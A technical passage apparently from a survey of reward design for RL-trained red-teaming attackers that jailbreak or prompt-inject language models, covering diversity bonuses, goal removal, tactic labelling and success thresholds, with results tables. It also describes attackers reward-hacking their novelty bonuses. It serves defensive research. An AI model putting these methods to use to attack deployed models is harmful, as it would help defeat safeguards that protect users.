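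Comparing only attacks on the same goal stops the attacker from earning a bonus just because its assigned goals vary. The attacker still has an incentive to drift off its goal, because moving to a neighbouring subject may change the embedding more than a new tactic would. *RedTopic* (2025) reports that attackers with assigned topics often reuse fixed templates, while attackers free to choose their topics cover few of them. A developer can't tell from one overall distance whether an attacker is reusing templates or covering too few topics.

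### Successive attempts, compared without their goal

Beutel and colleagues noticed that even when they gave their attacker varied goals, its attacks covered quite different subjects but followed the same pattern. They then had the attacker make several attempts at the same goal in sequence, and changed the novelty bonus to ignore the part of each embedding that concerns the goal.

After each attempt, a program tells the attacker whether it succeeded, warns it if the attack was too similar to an earlier one, and asks for a new, different attack. Training sequences contain five attempts. The first has nothing to be compared with, so it earns no novelty bonus. Each later attempt $x_T$ earns

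$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is an earlier attempt in the same sequence. The maximum picks out the closest earlier attempt, so this is a nearest-neighbour bonus with $k=1$. Each attempt is rewarded only for its own result, and training therefore gives the attacker no reason to plan, for example by saving a tactic for later.

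To calculate $\phi_{\text{style}}$, the researchers take a plain sample attack for every goal in the batch and embed it. A standard procedure called QR decomposition finds perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $Q$, from which all these sample embeddings can be built. The method then subtracts the part of each attack's embedding that lies along those directions:

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(x)=\phi(x)-\phi(x)\,QQ^{\top}$$

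Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with the goal on the first axis and the tactic on the second. Removing the goal means setting the first number to zero:

| Pair of attacks | Embeddings | Similarity before | Similarity after | Bonus before | Bonus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal, different tactics | (0.9, 0.436) and (0.9, −0.436) | 0.62 | −1 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Different goals, same tactic | (0.9, 0.436) and (−0.9, 0.436) | −0.62 | 1 | 1.62 | 0 |

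Before the removal, the pair with different goals would get the larger bonus, but afterwards only the pair with different tactics gets one. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so many remain after the removal, and the similarities usually fall between these extremes.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors that remain after the removal, so it can exaggerate tiny differences. The attacks (0.999, 0.045) and (0.999, −0.045) have a similarity of 0.996 before the removal, which means the texts are almost the same. Afterwards their similarity is −1, and they earn the maximum bonus for a difference that may be noise. The sample attacks also have their own style, so the directions taken from them probably contain some information about tactics as well as goals.

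On the injection task, the change raised the average style distance from 0.50 to 0.62 while the overall distance stayed at 0.20, although results varied considerably between runs.

### CoFiBreak's two rewards

CoFiBreak trains an attacker that writes a series of messages, usually five, which a program sends to the target one at a time. The attacker writes 28 such series for each goal, which form the group for calculating advantages. Only attacks that pass a success threshold can earn the two kinds of diversity reward.

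The coarse reward concerns named tactics. A language model reads the whole attack and states which of seven broad tactics each message uses, if any. A program converts these labels into shares, so an attack that uses tactic A in four messages and tactic B in one has shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The reward for attack $i$ is

$$R_i=-\sum_k p_{i,k}\log\bar p_k-\alpha\Big(-\sum_k p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}\Big)$$

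where $p_{i,k}$ is the share of tactic $k$ in the attack and $\bar p_k$ is its average share across the successful attacks in the group. The first sum is large when the attack uses tactics that are rare in the group. The second part subtracts a little from attacks that spread themselves over many tactics, with $\alpha=0.3$.

For example, suppose tactic A has an average share of 80% in the group and tactic B has 20%. An attack that uses only A earns 0.22, and one that uses only B earns 1.61. An attack with four messages of A and one of B earns 0.35, slightly more than A alone. Song and colleagues intended this so that the attacker can try a neglected tactic without giving up the one that works. But the attacker can also increase its reward by adding a message that doesn't help the attack succeed.

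Scoring the variety of the whole group would not work here, because every attack in the group would receive the same score and subtracting the group's average would cancel it.

The fine reward is meant to catch repetition within a tactic, such as always adopting the same persona or asking for the same output format. It uses distances between embeddings after LEACE has removed the goal from them. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes the linear relationship between an embedding and a label while changing the embedding as little as possible. CoFiBreak uses the goals as labels, so the average embedding becomes the same for every goal. LEACE removes only directions in which the goals' averages differ, whereas Beutel and colleagues remove everything along the sample attacks' directions, including what the samples have in common.

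Each successful attack earns one reward for its distance from the most similar successful attack in its group, and another for its average distance from its 16 nearest neighbours among recent attacks on all goals. The second reward is needed because all attacks in a group have the same goal, so comparisons within the group can't detect a template that the attacker uses once for each goal.

The researchers compute the initial eraser from 1,040 attacks on 104 goals, all written before reinforcement learning begins. As the attacker changes, they recalculate the goal directions every 20 updates. They also empty the store of recent attacks each time, because embeddings with different directions removed are not comparable.

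### What CoFiBreak's attacker achieved

Song and colleagues trained the attacker against Llama 3.1 8B and then tried its attacks, unchanged, on newer models. The table compares their attacker with four others on AdvBench. SEMA is also trained by reinforcement learning but has no diversity reward, TROJail is another trained attacker that holds conversations, and Crescendo uses a prompted general-purpose model. An attacker succeeds on a goal if at least one of its ten attacks works.

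| Attacker | Success on Llama 3.1 8B | Success on Claude Opus 4.6 | Distance with goals included | Distance after removing goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 98.8% | 71.0% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| SEMA | 97.1% | 24.4% | 0.338 | 0.174 |
| TROJail | 65.8% | 11.0% | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Crescendo | 85.8% | 36.0% | 0.408 | 0.259 |
| ADV-LLM | 93.8% | 1.9% | 0.305 | 0.004 |

CoFiBreak's attacks rank first for variety only after the goals are removed. With the goals included, they rank behind those of Crescendo and TROJail. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, TROJail's attacks were very slightly more varied than CoFiBreak's even after goal removal. SEMA also succeeded on more AdvBench goals than CoFiBreak against GPT-5-mini (26.9% to 20.0%).

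Distance after goal removal is close to what CoFiBreak's fine reward measures, although the researchers used a different embedding model for the test. They therefore also counted tactics, using a list of 397 from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) that was not used in training. An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new tactic, so they compared attackers at equal numbers of successes. They shuffled each attacker's successes 80 times and averaged the number of distinct tactics seen up to each point, as ecologists do when comparing species counts in samples of different sizes.

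By this count, CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many tactics as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its conversations contained slightly more tactics on average, 3.07 compared with 2.67, but that difference is too small to explain these ratios. The tactics that worked best differed between the three targets, so having many of them is useful in practice. An attacker specialised against one model could miss the tactics another is most vulnerable to.

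The researchers then trained versions with parts of the reward removed and tested them on 30 goals, with five attacks on each:

| Version | Successful attacks | Distance between attacks on the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| No reward for rare tactics | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| No reward for distance | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| Distance reward without goal removal | 70.7% | 0.220 |
| No success threshold | 41.3% | 0.321 |

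With 150 attacks per version, the smaller differences in success could easily be chance. The fourth row is the most informative about goal removal. The distances in this table include the goal, so that version's reward was closer to the test measure than the full reward was, yet its attacks were less varied. One explanation is that ordinary distance is a noisy measure of tactic, and removing the goal gave the attacker a clearer training signal.

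Replacing the embedding distance with either of two measures of shared wording left variety about the same (0.253 and 0.260) but lowered the success rate to 51.3% and 60.7%, respectively. Larger attackers were less varied under the same reward weights. An attacker with 14 billion parameters succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 44% for one with 3 billion, but its embedding distance was 0.193 instead of 0.224. A developer who switches to a stronger attacker may therefore have to raise the diversity weights again.

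### Describing the tactic before comparing it

Embedding bonuses have also failed on prompt injection, where attackers earned them with changes even less important than a change of subject. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding RL-Hammer for attacks that shared few word sequences or had embeddings far apart. According to He and colleagues, they reported that RL-Hammer earned the bonus by changing capital letters and wording or by adding irrelevant text, without changing its tactic. PISmith, the other attacker that He and colleagues studied, has an entropy bonus that shrinks once enough attacks succeed, so the pressure to explore weakens when the attacker has found something to repeat.

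PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, compares explanations of attacks instead of the attacks themselves. A language model explains how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as email addresses and account numbers. The system embeds these explanations and applies dictionary learning, which looks for a small set of vectors that can be combined to reproduce all the embeddings. PIPETTE uses 32 vectors, and each explanation should need only a few of them. A language model then names and describes each vector. Dabas and colleagues had developed this approach for jailbreaks. It can identify several tactics in one attack, and the developer doesn't have to list the tactics in advance.

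When the attacker succeeds with a new attack, a program finds the five dictionary entries that contribute most to reproducing its explanation. Another language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely those entries account for the attack. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this rating is the explainability score $E$, and the coverage reward is

$$R_{\text{cov}}(x)=s(x)\,\big(1-E(x)\big)$$

where $s(x)$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. An attack that the dictionary explains fully, with a rating of 5, earns nothing however new its wording is. A successful attack with a rating of 2 has a score of 0.25 and earns 0.75.

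Like any fixed reference set, a dictionary that never changed would let the attacker repeat one new tactic indefinitely. If the dictionary were built only from the latest attacks, the attacker could cycle back to old tactics. PIPETTE therefore rebuilds its dictionary every 25 updates, keeping the earlier explanations and adding new ones with scores below 0.5. The attacker can still repeat a new tactic for full reward until the next rebuild, up to 1,800 times at 72 attacks per update.

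The rating scale also lets an attacker earn as much by adding one new element to a familiar tactic as by inventing a new one. Under its instructions, the grader divides an attack into components and calculates how much of the attack the dictionary covers. If an attack has three critical components and the dictionary covers two, coverage is 67%, which gives a rating of 2. The grader then deducts a point for the missing critical component, so the rating falls to 1 and the attack earns the full coverage reward.

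He and colleagues used the same score to test whether each attacker kept discovering new tactics. They built dictionaries from each attacker's successes at several points in training and checked how well these explained attacks from a separate method, ChatInject. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B as the target and 0.35 with Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith's score stagnated or declined after the first two dictionaries. PIPETTE's score eventually reached about 0.60 and 0.77 with the same two targets.

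They had compared defences by training a target on each attacker's successful attacks. They also extended this comparison to PIPETTE's attacks, a second target and a second type of training. The table gives the success rate of the strongest unseen attack method, so lower is better. "Imitation" means that the target learned to copy its own behaviour on uncontaminated inputs.

| Target and type of training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
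|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's attacks produced the best defence in all four cases, which is the most direct evidence so far that covering more tactics helps defenders. With only 40 test cases, though, the gap between 20.0% and 27.5% is just three cases. PIPETTE's attacker also found more successful attacks than the others (8,299 against Qwen3-4B, compared with 7,132 for PISmith and 4,282 for RL-Hammer) and sampled them differently. The published ablation removes parts of the defender's training but keeps the coverage reward, so it doesn't measure how much of the benefit came from that reward.

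### What labels and goal removal can miss

A fixed list of tactics can only reward variety that its writers anticipated. A judge has to give a new tactic the closest existing label or none, and CoFiBreak gives no coarse reward to an attack without labels. Longer lists don't necessarily increase variety. Expanding CoFiBreak's list from 7 tactics to 20 lowered the distance between attacks from 0.259 to 0.229.

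How often an attacker uses each tactic matters as well as how many it uses. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) labels attacks from a list of 35 tactics and calculates an effective number of tactics, $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the labels in bits. An attacker that uses four tactics equally has an effective number of 4. If it uses one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the number falls to about 1.2. An attacker trained through self-play scored 4.6 and the alternative in the study scored 1.9, so even the more varied attacker concentrated on a small part of the list.

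Labels can also confuse tactics with goals. One entry in the list of 397 covers requests for suppliers of illegal goods, which is at least as much a goal as a tactic. An attacker could add that entry to its count by changing what it asks for.

Labelling errors are harder to measure. CoFiBreak's judge has to support each label with an exact quotation from the message, and a program discards any label whose quotation does not appear there. This removed 0.7% to 1.7% of labels during training. The check catches only invented quotations, so a label still passes if the judge quotes a real sentence but misinterprets it. PIPETTE has a similar problem, since He and colleagues have not compared their grader's ratings with human judgements.

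Linear methods for removing the goal leave nonlinear traces of it, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their embeddings may retain information about the goal that LEACE does not remove. Removal can also erase too much when two labels are correlated. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that erasing one attribute from embeddings of photographs and chest X-rays could also damage information about another, correlated attribute. In attacks, the two labels would be goal and tactic. If an attacker always uses a story for one goal and an exam answer for another, the average difference between the goals includes the difference between stories and exam answers. Erasing the goal then erases part of the tactic, so the reward undercounts the variety of tactics.

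The same study proves that such erasure can leave the first attribute detectable among examples that share the second. Two attacks that use the same tactic might therefore still look different because their goals differ, which is the problem goal removal was meant to fix.

CoFiBreak's updates may add to this confusion because they estimate each goal's average embedding from two recent attacks, and that average still reflects much of what is particular to those attacks, including their tactics. Averaging more attacks per goal would remove more of these particulars, unless the attacker had already settled on one tactic for each goal.

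## Ways of combining the signals into one reward

Each attack has at least two scores, one for success and one for novelty, but the training algorithm needs a single number to compare each attack with the average. The formula that combines the scores determines how much success an attacker can trade for novelty, and whether it gets any reward for failed attacks.

Developers use four main rules. Let $S$ be an attack's success score and $N$ its novelty score, both between 0 and 1.

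- A weighted sum adds the scores, as in $w_S S+w_N N$, where the weights set how much each score counts.
- A product multiplies them: $S\times N$.
- A threshold pays the novelty bonus only above a chosen level of success $\eta$, so the reward is $S+w_N N$ if $S>\eta$ and $S$ otherwise.
- A constraint makes the average of $N$ as large as possible while keeping the average of $S$ at or above a level $d$.

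### Three attacks under each rule

Consider a reliable attack that closely resembles earlier ones, a borderline attack that is fairly new, and a completely new attack that fails.

| Attack | Success | Novelty | Equal sum | Product | Sum with a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, familiar | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Borderline, fairly new | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
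| Failed, completely new | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The equal sum gives all three attacks the same reward, so training does not favor the ones that work. Weighting success more heavily only partly fixes this. Doubling its weight gives rewards of 1.9, 1.5 and 1.0, but the failed attack's 1.0 is still higher than the 0.9 given to an attack with a success score of 0.4 and a novelty score of 0.1. The curiosity reward of Hong and colleagues is a sum of this kind.

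Multiplying the scores gives the failed attack no reward, but it also ranks the borderline attack well above the reliable one, which a developer may not want. A gain in one score is multiplied by the other score, so for the reliable attack, 0.1 more novelty adds 0.09 to the reward, while 0.1 more success adds only 0.01. Weighting the scores doesn't help, since tripling every novelty score triples every reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. To make one score matter less, a developer has to narrow its range.

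With the threshold, the failed attack loses its bonus and the other two tie. The drawback is that the reward jumps at the threshold. A completely new attack earns 0.39 if its success score is 0.39 and 1.41 if its success score is 0.41, so a small error by the judge can change the reward by about one point.

If the judge's verdict is a plain yes or no, multiplying novelty by success has the same effect as a threshold. PIPETTE's coverage reward works this way. On its own, it would give a successful attack with a fully familiar tactic the same zero reward as a failed attack, so He and colleagues add a separate reward for success.

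The constraint has no column in the table because it applies to the average over many attacks. With $d=0.5$, the attacker could write only borderline attacks, or it could write the reliable attack five times out of nine and the failed one four times. Both choices give an average success of 0.5 and an average novelty of 0.5, so they rank equally under the rule, even though four-ninths of the attacks in the second case never work.

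### The full reward in OpenAI's study

Beutel and colleagues multiply four terms:

$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{seed}}\times R_{\text{div}}\times R_{\text{len}}$$

They found a product the most effective way to make the attacker pursue every aim at once without giving up on any of them. Two of the terms apply only to some of the attempts in a sequence:

| Term | What it measures | First attempt | Later attempts |
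|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{success}}$ | Whether the attack worked | Applies | Applies |
| $R_{\text{seed}}$ | Similarity to the sample attack in the attacker's prompt | Applies | Constant |
| $R_{\text{div}}$ | Difference in tactic from the closest earlier attempt | Constant | Applies |
| $R_{\text{len}}$ | Shortness | Applies | Applies |

For prompt injection, $R_{\text{success}}$ is the rule-based reward alone. For unsafe content, it is an equal average of two scores:

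$$R_{\text{success}}(y)=0.5\,P(\text{yes}\mid q,y)+0.5\,M(y)$$

where $P(\text{yes}\mid q,y)$ is the rule-based reward and $M(y)$ is the moderation score. In the paper, a small raised 2 follows the moderation term. It marks a footnote and does not mean that the score is squared.

The seed term compares the attack $x$ with the sample attack $x_g$. The samples are varied because the goals are, so an attacker that stays fairly close to each one can't write the same attack for every goal. The researchers pass the cosine similarity through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

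$$R_{\text{seed}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10\,(\cos(\phi(x),\,\phi(x_g))-0.75)}}$$

The seed term is 0.27 at a similarity of 0.65, 0.5 at 0.75, and 0.73 at 0.85. An exact copy of the sample gets the maximum, 0.92, but the samples rarely succeed, so the success term would keep its total reward low. On later attempts, the seed term would conflict with the diversity term, because the attacker would have to stay close to the same sample while moving away from its previous attacks.

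The diversity term starts from the tactic-focused distance, measured after projecting out the goal. This distance depends partly on the number of earlier attempts, since the closest of four texts is usually closer than a single text would be. The researchers therefore subtract the batch average, divide by the batch's standard deviation plus 0.1, and apply another sigmoid. If the average distance in a batch is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, attempts with distances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 get 0.92, 0.5 and 0.08 respectively.

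This makes the diversity term relative. If an attacker's attempts were all near-copies of each other, each would still get about 0.5, because none is much worse than the batch average. Training can still favour any attempt that stands out, but the reward doesn't fall just because the whole batch has become less diverse.

The length factor discourages the attacker from padding its attacks to make them look different. It is close to 1 up to a length of 100, falls until 200, and then stays constant. (The paper does not give the unit.) The factor is based on a sigmoid, which alone would give the longest attacks a factor of about 0.007. Beutel and colleagues rescale the sigmoid to run from 0.5 to 1, partly because they consider length less important than the other aims.

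They also rescale the brevity factor because a factor near zero harms training. At 0.007, raising an attack's success score from 0.1 to 0.9 would add less than 0.006 to the reward, even if the other factors were 1. The attacker would get almost no reward for learning to succeed until it had also learned to be brief. With the rescaled factor, the same improvement adds about 0.40.

Only the length factor has an explicit minimum. With the figures above, an attempt at a distance of 0.1 would have a diversity factor of about 0.007, so the product would still reflect little of the attacker's gain in success.

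For example, a later attempt might have a length of 150, a rule score of 0.8, a moderation score of 0.6 and an average distance for its batch. If the constant for the unused seed term is 1, its reward is 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.26.

### An average inside the product

The average in $R_{\text{success}}$ is a weak point, because it allows one kind of success to replace the other. Suppose the attacker's goal is to get advice on laundering money:

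| Target's answer | Rule score | Moderation score | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering advice that the classifier flags | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Insults, with no laundering advice | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Laundering advice that the classifier misses | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker that ignores its goal and provokes insults earns half of the maximum success reward when the two success signals are averaged, and nothing when they are multiplied. The other three terms don't correct this, because none of them checks the target's answer. In training, the attacker mostly earned only the moderation half.

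Multiplying the two scores would fix this problem, but an answer that meets the goal would then receive almost no reward whenever the classifier missed it. OpenAI's moderation model is less accurate on illicit advice than on most of the other categories it covers, so multiplying would discourage attacks on some of the goals for which a separate check is most useful.

Multiplying the scores would also slow learning at the start. An answer with a rule score of 0.02 and a moderation score of 0.3 earns the attacker a usable reward of 0.16 from the average, but only 0.006 from the product. In the footnote, Beutel and colleagues mention multiplication as an alternative that would change how the attacker learns, but they don't report a comparison.

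### DiveR-CT's minimum level of success

Zhao and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to prefer a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83. Both are failures by the target, the classifier is imperfect, and a person might find the lower-scoring reply worse. DiveR-CT therefore asks only that the average score reach a minimum, and leaves the attacker free to pursue variety beyond that. In simplified form, the objective is:

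$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[N(x)+\lambda\,(S(y)-d)\big]$$

$N(x)$ stands for the bonuses for new wording and meaning, along with small entropy and KL terms. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a weight on success that changes during training. If average success is below $d$, the bracket after $\lambda$ is negative on average, and the minimisation raises $\lambda$, which gives success more weight. If average success is above $d$, the minimisation lowers $\lambda$ towards zero.

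With $d=0.5$, the three attacks from the first table would score as follows:

| Attack | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, familiar | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Borderline, fairly new | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failed, completely new | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

At any moment, the constraint is therefore a weighted sum with the usual faults, but its weight changes with the attacker's recent results.

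The multiplier starts at 1. After each batch, leaving out a small momentum term, the program applies the update

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda\,e^{0.2\,\lambda\,(d-\bar S)}$$

where $\bar S$ is the batch's average success score. If the minimum is 0.7 and the average is 0.4, a multiplier of 1 rises to about 1.06, while a multiplier of 5 rises to about 6.75. The researchers' settings cap it at 10. They add a second constraint, with its own multiplier, to keep attacks readable, and divide the combined training signal by 1 plus both multipliers. When both are 1, the variety terms make up a third of the total weight. When the success multiplier is at its cap and the other is 1, they make up a twelfth.

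The multiplier reacts with a delay, so success rises and falls in waves. Once the attacker meets the minimum, the multiplier falls, the attacker shifts towards novelty, success drops below the minimum, and the multiplier rises again. Zhao and colleagues think the waves may help by moving the attacker away from its established strategies. They can accept this instability because they want the attacks collected throughout training, not the final attacker. A developer who planned to keep using the attacker would have to check that training had not ended when success was low.

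The researchers compared DiveR-CT with the curiosity method, which gives success a fixed weight. They chose the weights to produce similar success rates:

| Method and setting | Success rate | Variety of wording (SelfBLEU) | Average distance in meaning | Effective variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
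| Curiosity, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

As before, higher numbers in the last three columns mean more variety. DiveR-CT leads on every measure at every level, although some of the gaps are within the standard errors.

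DiveR-CT also differs from the curiosity method in its novelty bonus, which compares each attack with its nearest neighbours rather than with the whole history. A version of DiveR-CT that uses the whole history gives a cleaner test of the constraint. At the same success rate of 69.2%, its effective variety of meaning was 0.117, compared with 0.084 for the curiosity method and 0.123 for the nearest-neighbour version. By this measure, most of the improvement came with the constraint. However, the whole-history version scored slightly lower than the curiosity method on variety of wording (0.792 to 0.802).

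The results also show that a fixed weight is hard to choose. Lowering the curiosity method's weight from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced its success rate by about 18 percentage points, and lowering it to 0.3 reduced the rate by another 25. A weight that suits one bonus can also be wrong for another. With the nearest-neighbour bonus and the same weight of 0.4, the method's success rate was 48.1% instead of 69.2%. DiveR-CT's success rates stayed within four percentage points of the chosen minimums, even though the minimum applies to the average score and the success rate is the share of replies that score above 0.5.

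Changing the target model caused the same difficulty. The curiosity method's success rate fell sharply at its default weight of 1.0 against Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which are harder to attack. When successes are rare, a fixed sum lets the attacking model earn reward more easily through novelty than through successful attacks. DiveR-CT, with a minimum of 0.6, succeeded more often against both targets and produced more varied attacks.

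Zhao and colleagues also expected a minimum to reduce the attacker's incentive to exploit quirks of the classifier. They rescored the attacks with a second classifier that was not used in training. An attacker rewarded only for success did much worse by this measure, while DiveR-CT's success rate was higher than the curiosity method's at all three levels. The paper names one model as the second classifier in its main text and a different one in its appendix, so it is unclear which produced these results.

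### CoFiBreak's threshold

A constraint on the average tolerates individual attacks that fail. CoFiBreak instead tests each attack, and only those that pass can earn a diversity reward. Song and colleagues calculate the success score as

$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(c+d)$$

where GPT-4.1-mini rates the target's final answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). An attack passes if $S$ exceeds 0.45 and a program can read its messages as a numbered list.

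This is the formula from *Learning to Attack and Defend* on a smaller scale, so a relevant, detailed but harmless answer can still score 0.5, which is enough to pass. If the judge ever rates an answer this way, the attacker could earn a diversity reward for eliciting a harmless answer.

The researchers tried four thresholds, each on 30 goals with five attacks per goal:

| Threshold | Successful attacks | Goals with at least one success | Distance between attacks on the same goal |
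|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |
| 0.3 | 62.7% | 93.3% | 0.270 |
| 0.45 | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| 0.6 | 56.7% | 86.7% | 0.268 |

Having a threshold clearly matters, but the evidence for setting it at 0.45 is weaker, since 0.45 beat 0.3 by only six attacks out of 150.

The attacker trained with a threshold of 0 still succeeded on 26 of the 30 goals, compared with 28 at 0.45, so its main drawback was wasted attempts. Its attacks were further apart, but the distance measure includes failed attacks, so some of the extra variety may come from attacks that failed in different ways.

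The weights still need to be sensible when the reward uses a threshold. When the researchers roughly doubled all the diversity weights from their usual level, the share of goals with at least one success fell from 93.3% to 73.3%. In a separate test with a higher weight on rare tactics, raising the weight on distance within the group from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced the share of successful attacks from 53.3% to 36.0%, which was lower than with no effective threshold.

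The diversity reward can count against a successful attack. CoFiBreak compares each passing attack with the others that pass, so attacks with common tactics get a negative diversity advantage. Suppose 21 of the 28 attacks on a goal succeed and the judge gives each attack either full marks or zero. Each successful attack then has a success advantage of +0.58, and each failed one has −1.73. If a successful attack has a tactic advantage of −1, the usual weight of 0.7 brings its total to −0.12 before the distance rewards are added. Training then makes the attack slightly less likely, even though it worked. This is useful when one tactic dominates, but with large weights it can suppress attacks faster than the attacker finds replacements.

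The threshold also delays the diversity reward, because CoFiBreak gives none to a group in which fewer than two attacks pass. An attacker that rarely succeeds at first therefore trains almost entirely on the success reward, at the stage when a lone success gets the most weight. Jailbreak-R1 avoids this by rewarding variety before it requires success.

### Putting the signals on the same scale

Weights can be misleading when the scores vary by different amounts. If success is either 0 or 1 while novelty stays between 0.45 and 0.55, success will account for nearly all the differences in an equally weighted sum. He and colleagues give this as a reason to normalise each score separately before adding them. For each score $r_i$, they subtract the group's average $\mu_i$, divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and then apply the weights:

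$$A=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The usual method adds the scores first and normalises the total.

The difference is easiest to see in a group of four attacks with equal weights. Two fail, one succeeds with a familiar tactic, and one succeeds with a slightly new tactic that earns a coverage reward of 0.25:

| Attack | Success | Coverage | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
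|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two failures | 0 | 0 | −0.99 | −1.58 |
| Success, familiar tactic | 1 | 0 | +0.77 | +0.42 |
| Success, slightly new tactic | 1 | 0.25 | +1.21 | +2.73 |

The new tactic is worth a quarter as much as success if the program adds the scores before normalising them, but slightly more than success if it normalises them first. A coverage reward of 1 would give the new tactic the same advantage, because normalisation keeps only the relative differences between attacks in the group.

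Normalising the scores separately also preserves novelty's weight in groups where every attack succeeds, whereas adding them before normalising would cancel that weight. But this method is still a weighted sum, so it doesn't distinguish between the three attacks in the first table, whose success and novelty scores have the same spread.

The main danger of normalisation is that it magnifies trivial differences. Suppose three attacks have novelty scores of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Their standard deviation is about 0.008, so their normalised scores are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would normalise to the same values. The attacker would then get a strong training signal from a difference that may come from noise in the embeddings.

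CoFiBreak prevents this by dividing by the standard deviation or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. For tactic scores the minimum is 0.1, which would reduce the values in the example to −0.1, 0 and +0.1. For embedding distances Song and colleagues chose 0.01, which would hardly help here because the values would still be −1, 0 and +1. Beutel and colleagues add 0.1 to their standard deviation for a similar purpose. If the three scores were a whole batch, their diversity factors would be about 0.39, 0.5 and 0.61.

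PIPETTE has no such minimum, but its grader rates in whole points, so very small differences are less likely. A one-point disagreement about a single attack could still have a large effect.

Magnified novelty is most harmful when every attack in a group fails. With a plain sum, the attacks then differ only in novelty, so training reinforces the most unusual failures as strongly as it would reinforce successes. PIPETTE and CoFiBreak avoid this by giving failed attacks no novelty reward. Multiplying the raw scores does not fully avoid it. If two failed attacks both have a success score of 0.01 and have novelty scores of 0.2 and 0.8, their products are 0.002 and 0.008, which normalisation turns into −1 and +1.

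This may be one reason why the diversity term that Padmakumar and colleagues added to their success reward helped in some runs but made others collapse. It is probably not the only reason, because the untrained attacker already succeeded about a third of the time on the training goals, so probably only the harder goals had groups without any success.

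## How the combined reward performed in OpenAI's experiments

In 2024, Beutel and colleagues tested their combined reward against GPT-4 Turbo, a safety-trained OpenAI model, using attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work. Song and colleagues list the attacker's weights as closed, and *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown in 2026.

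### What the researchers measured

One experiment concerned unsafe content and the other prompt injection. For unsafe content, the attackers trained on 5,000 goals and were tested on 654 others. For prompt injection, they trained on 4,664 goals and were tested on 1,102 others. The injection attackers added text to web pages during training, but to the output of software tools in the test.

The researchers trained three attackers with each method and averaged the results. In the test, every attacker made ten attempts in a row at each goal, including those trained only on single attempts. After each attempt, a program prompted the attacker for a new, different attack. The sampling temperature was 0, so an attacker always produced its most probable next word, and its attacks could differ only when its input did.

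An attack meant to elicit unsafe content counted as successful if the target's answer got a moderation score above 0.5. For injection attacks, the rule written for each goal determined success. Variety was the average cosine distance between attacks, calculated once on their whole embeddings and once after removing the directions associated with the goals. The second measure is called tactic distance below.

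The researchers calculated these figures from all the attacks made at the same attempt number, so the distances mainly compare attacks on different goals. An attacker that used the same ten tactics in the same order for every goal would get a low tactic distance, even though a developer might be satisfied with it.

### Results on unsafe content

| Method | Success by moderation score | Overall distance | Tactic distance |
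|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Moderation score only | 96% ± 5 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
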